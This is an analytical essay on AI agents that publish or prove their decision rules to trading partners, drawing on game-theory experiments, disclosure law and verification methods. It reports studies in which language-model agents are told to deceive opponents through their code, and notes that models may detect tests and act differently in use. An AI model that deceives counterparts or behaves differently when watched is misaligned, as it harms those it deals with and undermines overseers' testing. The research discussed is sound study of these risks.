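Most of the 21 entries did much worse at reading code than their authors had hoped. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that analysis failed so thoroughly that the top three places went to programs that ignored their opponent's code and played randomly. Luck helped these three, because in another 100 runs of the same programs they came third, sixth and seventh on average, behind two programs that had defected against nearly everyone. The new leader waited nine seconds before defecting,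 so that an opponent that ran its code twice would exceed the time limit and score nothing.

### Language models as readers of code

Software can now read such programs much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed language models the code of 239 policies from a public library for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each policy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. To check that the models weren't relying on revealing names, the researchers removed comments and hid the policies' names. In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

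| Model | Original code | Policy names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models lost little accuracy without the names, so they must have been following the logic of the code. They made more mistakes with policies that involve chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. More recently, AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind Duclaux and colleagues' results on program games.

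Even 88% accuracy could be useful to the supplier's sales manager. Suppose, as before, that 20% of retailers run agents that copy her move and the rest run agents that always defect. If a model reads both kinds of program correctly 88% of the time and classifies a retailer's agent as one that copies her move, her confidence that it does rises from 20% to about 65%. She needs only 25% confidence to ship the full order. This assumes that the retailer runs the code it published and hasn't written it to fool the model.

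The test also didn't measure how an agent responds to a short delivery, which the supplier needs to know. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all count as cooperative in the test, because all three cooperate with a partner that never defects. But a selfish supplier would treat them very differently, since she could cheat an always-cooperate agent every week and it would still cooperate.

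### Programs written for an opponent to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. The agents all ran on Kimi K2, a model from 2025, but had different instructions. Selfish agents tried to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents did the same but avoided deceiving or exploiting anyone. Deceptive agents were free to mislead their opponents, including through how they wrote their code.

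Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a program to play ten rounds, after seeing the program the other had used in the previous stage. The programs could also read each other's current code during play.

Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation the most and were the only ones to use feints often, but they didn't score much more than their opponents. Selfish and deceptive agents took moderate advantage of cooperative ones.

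The researchers then used the average scores to simulate populations in which successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, players collected coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. In this game, selfish agents took over from any starting mix. Deceptive agents therefore didn't reliably win, but making code readable didn't reliably eliminate them. These results come from a single model and ten runs of each pairing.

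The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first stage, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also got simpler, and many became variants of tit-for-tat that only reacted to the opponent's moves. Over ten rounds, a program can respond to what its opponent does without analysing the opponent's code. Reading a rule should matter more in a one-off deal, such as when a supplier has a single large order to fill.

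Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, studied agents that take turns reading each other's code. On its turn, an agent uses o4-mini to try to write the program that does best against the other's code, then tests the program and revises it using the errors and scores. In three simple games where both players always received the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best outcome. In a harder game about gathering food together, their performance was unstable and fell in the later stages.

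None of these games gave either player a reason to cheat. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the same method would probably lead to mutual defection. The programs the agents write don't read the opponent's code themselves, so the best reply to any of them is to defect. The sales manager is in the same position when she reads the rules of a purchasing agent that must move at the same time as she does.

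### Policies in plain language

Glass replaced code with short documents in ordinary English. In his game, a player called the dictator has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the other player or takes everything. The dictator's document states a rule for deciding, which can depend on the other player's document. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and applies the dictator's rule.

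Each of nine policies played both roles against every policy, including a copy of itself. The table shows how many of the nine each policy shared with, and how many shared with it.

| Policy | Rule | Shared with | Received from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
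| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with those who seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the other policy would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share if the other's choice depends on whom it meets | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
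| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Conditional policies did best because players gave up little by sharing compared with what they gained when others shared with them. Glass assumed that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so taking all 60 was worth 4.11 points and receiving half was worth 3.43. A dictator who shared therefore lost 0.68 points, while the recipient gained 3.43, about five times as much. Selfish never gave up those points, but only Generous shared with it. The ranking depends on the choice of policies, but cooperation survived in Glass's simulated populations as long as two players who shared with each other did better than two who took.

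Generous did badly partly because three of the conditional policies took from it. Conditional cooperator took from Generous because Generous doesn't reciprocate, and Intelligence did so because Generous treats everyone alike. The coalition took from overly generous players to keep their numbers down. If nobody in a population is selfish, unconditional sharers earn as much as conditional ones and can become common, and any selfish player who arrived could then profit from them.

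Chivalry instead protects generous players by taking from anyone who would take from them. The coalition and Chivalry therefore punished each other, though both are meant to reward cooperation and deter selfishness. In simulations with strong selection, Mirror, Conditional cooperator and the coalition came to dominate about 80% of starting populations, and Generous all but disappeared. In the other 20%, Chivalry and Generous both survived. Chivalry follows the same rule as the sample entry in the 2013 tournament.

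### Misreadings instead of missing proofs

When two copies of Mirror meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule, a problem that Kalai and colleagues noticed with matching commitments. Löb's theorem settles the matter for FairBot. In Glass's game, the language model chose sharing on the grounds that a reciprocal policy is cooperative in spirit. Cooperation between the two copies therefore depends on how the model interprets the rule.

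When Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choice as the original model in 79 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as whether a policy was generous enough to deserve the coalition's punishment. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter wrongly blocked eight decisions involving the Chivalry document, so another model made them.

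Without a proof, FairBot may miss a chance to cooperate, but it is never cheated. A language model that misreads a document may miss that chance too, but it may also cooperate with someone who is about to cheat it. Being misread is also harmful. In Glass's game, a policy lost about five times as much when another player wrongly took from it as when it wrongly shared. A retailer therefore has good reason to write a rule that different readers will interpret the same way.

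### An assistant that reads for a person

A sales manager could ask an AI assistant to read the purchasing agent's policy for her. Most participants in Duffy and colleagues' experiments made mistakes against grim trigger even though they knew the rule. An assistant could do the arithmetic, even for rules much too long for a person to study.

Retailers wouldn't always benefit from such careful readers. An assistant looking for the most profitable response would also find the clause that accepts deliveries up to 2% short. Better reading makes a well-designed conditional rule more effective, but it also makes loopholes and unconditional generosity cost the retailer more.

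Plain-language policies could also let a person submit a policy in return. She has no source code, but she can write that she will ship in full as long as the agent pays promptly for full deliveries, and the agent can read that. Glass notes that his format is open to human participants for this reason. In his game, though, the language model carries out whatever the document says. A person can write one thing and do another, so she would still need to bind herself, for instance by letting her assistant place the shipping orders.

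The assistant may understand what it reads about another agent but misjudge how to act on it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. This can make sense if similar agents tend to make the same choice. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls.

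Models also overestimated how similar they were to other models after reading their explanations. On very hard exam questions, different models' answers often disagreed. The models achieved 2% of the possible gain from cooperating when Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from those answers, and 62% when each model judged similarity itself from the other's answers and reasoning. The extra cooperation came from a mistaken belief that a dishonest partner could encourage. For example, a retailer could publish an explanation that makes its agent sound similar to the supplier's assistant.

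### Agents that care only about points

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first in a population with equal shares of each model and then after the more successful models had spread.

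| Arrangement | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with records of their past moves | 32% | – |
| New partners, with records that also cover their earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator with a public plan | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

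The mediator comes closest to a published and verified rule. Each model proposed a plan for how the mediator would play for any model that delegated to it, and the models then voted on the plans. Everyone knew the winning plan before deciding whether to delegate, and the mediator had to follow it. The plan could, for example, have the mediator cooperate only if everyone had delegated. The mediator worked much better than records of past behaviour. More detailed records seemed to work less well than simpler ones, though the difference was small compared with the variation between games. Tewolde and colleagues left games with readable source code for future work.

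People would probably respond differently to the same arrangements. Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, while many of Karpus and colleagues' American participants cooperated in a single round, even with an AI. A dislike of unequal outcomes also almost never appeared in the models' reasoning, though it mattered to many of the students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment.

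Simulated suppliers could therefore mislead a retailer that used them to test a rule before publishing it. Agents that care only about points would accept the extortionate rule that pays promptly for only 30% of full deliveries, because shipping in full still earns them slightly more, but some human suppliers would refuse out of resentment. The simulation would also leave out people who feel less guilt about cheating a machine than about cheating a person. Simulated players without guilt or aversion to machines would show no machine penalty, so the retailer could not test whether publishing the rule removes it.

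## What deployed AI systems publish about their behaviour and what can be verified

In a laboratory game, the machine's whole policy can fit in one sentence. A real purchasing agent in late 2026 is more likely to be a language model that follows the retailer's instructions, combined with ordinary software that places orders and releases payments. Nobody can write down what this system will do in every situation. Still, the law often entitles the sales manager to know that she is dealing with an AI, and the model's developer may have published how it wants the model to behave. She may also be able to check parts of the system.

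### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must be told no later than the first interaction. The article does not require companies to explain how their AI makes decisions.

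The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act six days earlier, postponed some of the Act's deadlines but not this one, according to the law firm COBALT. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes a grace period for older systems, which ended on 2 December and covered only the machine-readable marking of generated content. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

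The duty protects people who deal with an AI at work as well as consumers, so it covers the sales manager. If her company's own agent dealt with the retailer's, no notice would be necessary, because the duty doesn't cover communication between machines. In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that "I am a digital assistant" is too vague and that a notice in the terms of use doesn't count. If she asks the agent whether it is an AI, it must tell her.

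The Commission also published non-binding guidelines in July. *EU AI Act Update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that under these guidelines an autonomous agent must also disclose whom it acts for, and repeat this at key steps such as authorisation. This disclosure may slightly reduce the machine penalty, though experiments that told people whom a machine was acting or earning for had mixed results.

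The guidelines exclude simple rule-based automation because it doesn't count as AI. A program that only applies tit-for-tat to invoices might therefore need no notice, even though its policy is the easiest kind to publish in full.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* lists 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, and disclosure that the chatbot is an AI is a common element. An older type of law deals with commercial deception. California's, *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (Public.Law), prohibits using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and encourage a sale or influence a vote. A company that discloses the bot is not liable under that section, even if the bot then misdescribes the company's payment policy, though the company might still be liable under other laws.

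Maine's law is broader in one respect, because it does not require an intent to deceive. FindLaw's *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10. Commerce and Trade § 1500-DD* covers any use of a chatbot in trade that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing the chatbot is human, unless the company gives clear notice. But the law protects only consumers, so it would probably not cover a sales manager acting for a supplier.

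These laws require the kind of disclosure that reduced cooperation in several experiments, but leave the possible remedy up to companies. If the remedy works, the laws make it more valuable, because a company can no longer avoid the machine penalty by not disclosing that its agent is a machine.

### What developers publish

Developers of large language models publish much longer documents about how they want their models to behave. These documents are a form of policy disclosure. However, a supplier can use them only if she knows which model the agent runs on, and Article 50 does not require the retailer to tell her.

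Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company intends its Claude models to have. It distinguishes "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from everyone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing their interests. It should also be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat hostile ones with suspicion. This resembles a conditional policy, but leaves Claude to judge what counts as courtesy or hostility and how to respond.

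The sales manager's role in the conversation would also be unclear. Anthropic classes people who type messages to Claude as users, who are principals, but it classes the other party in a negotiation as a non-principal. A sales manager who negotiates by typing directly to the retailer's agent fits both descriptions. How much weight Claude gives her requests may therefore depend on how the retailer has set up the conversation.

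The retailer would be what Anthropic calls an operator, a business that builds a service on Claude. Operators give Claude instructions in a system prompt, which the person in the conversation usually can't see. Claude should generally follow unusual instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. An instruction to contest every delivery that is more than 1% short would probably qualify, and so might an instruction to settle small shortfalls without dispute. The supplier could therefore face either policy under the same published document.

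OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks models to consider the plausible goals of third parties when interpreting instructions, and to favour approaches that cause little disruption to non-users. It also puts the operator's instructions well above a customer's wishes. In one example, a car dealer's bot should refuse when a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The *Model Spec* prohibits agents from engaging in high-risk activities, including deception, unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them. A supplier who can't read an agent's instructions therefore can't check whether they authorise deception.

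OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory and monitoring. OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. This promise does not cover an agent that a retailer builds on the same model.

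### Why principles predict less than a simple rule

Suppose a supplier's delivery arrives 3% short because a lorry broke down. An agent that plays tit-for-tat and counts a short delivery as defection will contest the invoice. An honest, considerate agent could pay in full and ask for the missing goods, pay 97%, or contest the invoice politely. Anthropic's principles are compatible with all three responses, so the supplier can't work out from them what a shortfall will cost her.

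This vagueness is deliberate. OpenAI uses what it calls decision rubrics, lists of considerations for the model to weigh, because it doesn't think a single mechanical rule can settle difficult cases. A model that can take the broken lorry into account may well be a better trading partner, but it is harder to predict, so it deters short deliveries less effectively.

A broad commitment to honesty could still be useful, because the supplier can ask the agent how it will treat a short delivery and so get a specific rule that the document doesn't contain. If she has good reason to think the agent is honest, its answer is better evidence than cheap talk. However, the agent may have instructions not to discuss the matter, and the retailer can change the agent's instructions after it has answered honestly. A model may also be wrong about how it will act, or depart from its announcement, as some did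 in the experiments by Shi and colleagues.

### How closely models follow the documents

OpenAI doesn't present the *Model Spec* as an exact description of how its models behave. The document usually describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind it. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation that comes up in use.

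In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible. The table gives the compliance rates OpenAI measured.

| Model | Compliance with the *Model Spec* |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Compliance has improved since GPT-4o, though OpenAI attributes a small part of this to judging older models by newer policies. The figures don't mean that GPT-5.4 Thinking breaks the rules in 13% of ordinary conversations, because the scenarios include a few examples for each statement, whereas some issues come up constantly in real conversations and others almost never.

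Occasional lapses would matter less to a supplier than a vague rule. Suppose an agent had a clear rule to pay promptly for every full delivery and followed it 87% of the time. With the payoffs used throughout, a supplier would average about 67 points by shipping in full, compared with 30 if she shipped short and the agent always contested the invoice. But over ten deliveries, the chance of no lapses would be only about 25%. A supplier who responded to the first unfair dispute by shipping short from then on would usually end a profitable relationship early. Cooperation with an unreliable agent therefore depends on suppliers forgiving some lapses, and a retailer could help by publishing the agent's error rate along with its rule.

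Anthropic uses a different scale, so its results are hard to compare with OpenAI's. An unofficial guide also called *Claude’s Constitution* reports scores from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which cover 15 aspects of the constitution on a scale from −3 to +3. The model scored +1.46 on ethics, the highest of the four models compared. That suggests progress, but a supplier can't use the score to estimate how likely an invoice is to be paid. The guide also notes that Claude assesses the constitution using values that the constitution helped to instil.

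### Behaviour under test and in use

A model that passes every test might still behave differently with suppliers. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. Language models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. The *Model Spec* asks them to act as if their actions have real effects even when they are probably in a test, but developers need to test whether they comply.

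Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results for safety problems. OpenAI calls the method imperfect because what people ask changes over time and the original circumstances are difficult to reconstruct faithfully.

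The method also works poorly for repeated games because it replaces only the last reply in a conversation that an older model shaped. A supplier wants to know how a whole relationship develops, and a new agent that disputed an early invoice might never reach the situation in the test.

### Proving which model ran

A supplier who has read the documents and the test results may still doubt that the retailer uses the model and instructions it claims to. Three techniques can help her check, and they differ mainly in whom she must trust.

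The simplest method of verification is a signed record. The retailer first publishes fingerprints, or hashes, of the model and its system prompt. Each is a short number computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever anyone alters the file. The company that hosts the model then attaches a record to each reply, containing the fingerprints, the time and the text, and signs it with a secret key. The supplier checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.

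Signing adds almost no overhead and prevents the retailer from altering the record later. The supplier can also see whether the prompt has changed since last month, even if the retailer keeps its wording secret. But the signature proves only what the hosting company reported. If that company ran a cheaper model but signed the usual fingerprint, the record would look the same.

With hardware attestation, the supplier relies on a chip manufacturer instead of the hosting company. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When a program starts in a protected area of the chip, the processor computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with the key, usually together with a random number from the supplier to show that the signature is new. If the program is public and loads only a model and prompt with the right fingerprints, the supplier has good evidence that they produced the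 reply. The protection usually slows large models only slightly. However, it depends on the chip's defences, which researchers have broken several times.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics and needs no special chip. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model, which works like a fingerprint. The operator then translates the model's calculations into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that the committed model turns this input into this output. The supplier can check the proof quickly without learning anything else about the model. For a large language model, producing the proof has typically taken orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, which is hard to justify for routine messages about invoices.

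| Technique | Whom the supplier must trust | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Whoever signs it | Almost nothing |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker and its physical security | Usually a small slowdown |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Far more computation than the model itself |

None of these techniques automatically stops a retailer from choosing among genuine replies. Language models usually include some randomness, so the same message can produce different replies. If an agent would accept a fair price 90% of the time, a retailer that runs it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one refusal, which the retailer can send to the supplier with a valid proof. To prevent this, the system has to log every run, or both sides have to agree on the source of randomness in advance.

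### Why this doesn't prove how the model will act

Even a perfect proof of this kind covers a reply the agent has already given, not its whole policy. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player can face about 350,000 histories of earlier moves. Tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's last move, but a language model might react to any part of the history and to the wording of the supplier's messages.

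Inspecting the model's weights doesn't solve this either, because nobody can yet work out from these billions of numbers what the model will do in every case.

Knowing which model runs does let people rely on earlier tests. An auditor could give the agent 300 mock orders, record its fingerprints and publish the results. If the agent never wrongly contested an invoice, the auditor could be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 1% of similar orders. A supplier who later sees the same fingerprints knows that the results apply to the agent she is dealing with. Without the fingerprints, she couldn't tell whether the retailer had given the auditor a better agent. The estimate holds only for orders like those in the test, and only if the agent doesn't treat mock orders differently.

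Timing is another weakness. The supplier ships before the agent pays, and even if the record is valid on the day she ships, the retailer is free to run a different agent when the invoice arrives. She would discover the change only after delivering the goods.

### Putting a small rule around the model

A retailer can avoid much of this difficulty by taking the important decision away from the language model. The model could discuss orders and delivery dates, while a short program controls the money. For example, a bank or other third party could hold the payment in escrow and follow this rule:

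```
before shipment: take a deposit of the full price from the retailer
if the carrier reports a complete delivery: pay the supplier
otherwise: hold the deposit until both sides settle the dispute
```

The supplier can check every case in a minute. The model can't withdraw the deposit, whatever it writes in the chat, so she doesn't need to know which model it is. Attestation also becomes more informative, because a fingerprint of this program does reveal its policy. Even a zero-knowledge proof would take little compute, because the program does so little computation. The retailer's payment depends on the supplier's delivery, much as the machine that moves second copies the human's move.

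The rule is only as predictable as the information it receives. If the language model decides whether a delivery is complete, the payment again depends on the model's discretion. A carrier's count of the boxes is harder for the retailer to manipulate, but a supplier might ship half-empty boxes. A model that inspected photographs could catch that, though it would make the payment harder to predict.

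One compromise is to let the model be more generous than the rule but never less. For instance, it could release the money after the lorry breaks down but could not withhold payment for a full delivery. This would guarantee the supplier a minimum, but she might start to ship short and hope to be paid anyway. With the usual payoffs, shipping in full remains more profitable as long as the model pays for fewer than half of short deliveries, and the retailer could program a limit on how often it does so.

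OpenAI has proposed something similar for a different purpose. It wants agents to work within a "scope of autonomy", recorded in a structured form with fields such as permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. The platform can check and enforce these limits. Each scope also includes a timer that stops the agent until someone confirms a new scope.

These limits protect the agent's user, not the people the agent deals with. In one example, an assistant can spend up to $4,000 on a business trip. Publishing that figure would help a hotel charge more without assuring it that the assistant will honour a booking. A retailer should therefore publish its payment rule but keep its budget private. If it puts the rule and the budget in separate programs, it can prove the rule without revealing the budget.

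A payment rule also doesn't cover whether the agent will bargain hard over the price or order again next month, and a supplier may care more about those questions than about one invoice.

### Evidence from the field

No published field study seems to have given some customers or negotiators an AI agent's rule, or a way to check it, and compared them with others who knew only that they faced an AI. Whether the results of laboratory games carry over to real disclosures is therefore unknown. Deals such as Walmart's show that suppliers will negotiate with software, but without a comparison group they can't show whether knowing the software's rule would change how suppliers treat it.

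Suppliers may not read the documents that already exist. OpenAI writes the *Model Spec* mainly for its own employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, a list that doesn't include the other party to a deal. A purchasing agent's payment rule would be much shorter and more obviously useful to suppliers, but they would still have to notice, understand and believe it.

The new law also prevents companies in the EU from measuring the machine penalty by not telling some suppliers that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies can still run experiments in which every supplier gets the required notice but only some see the agent's rule.
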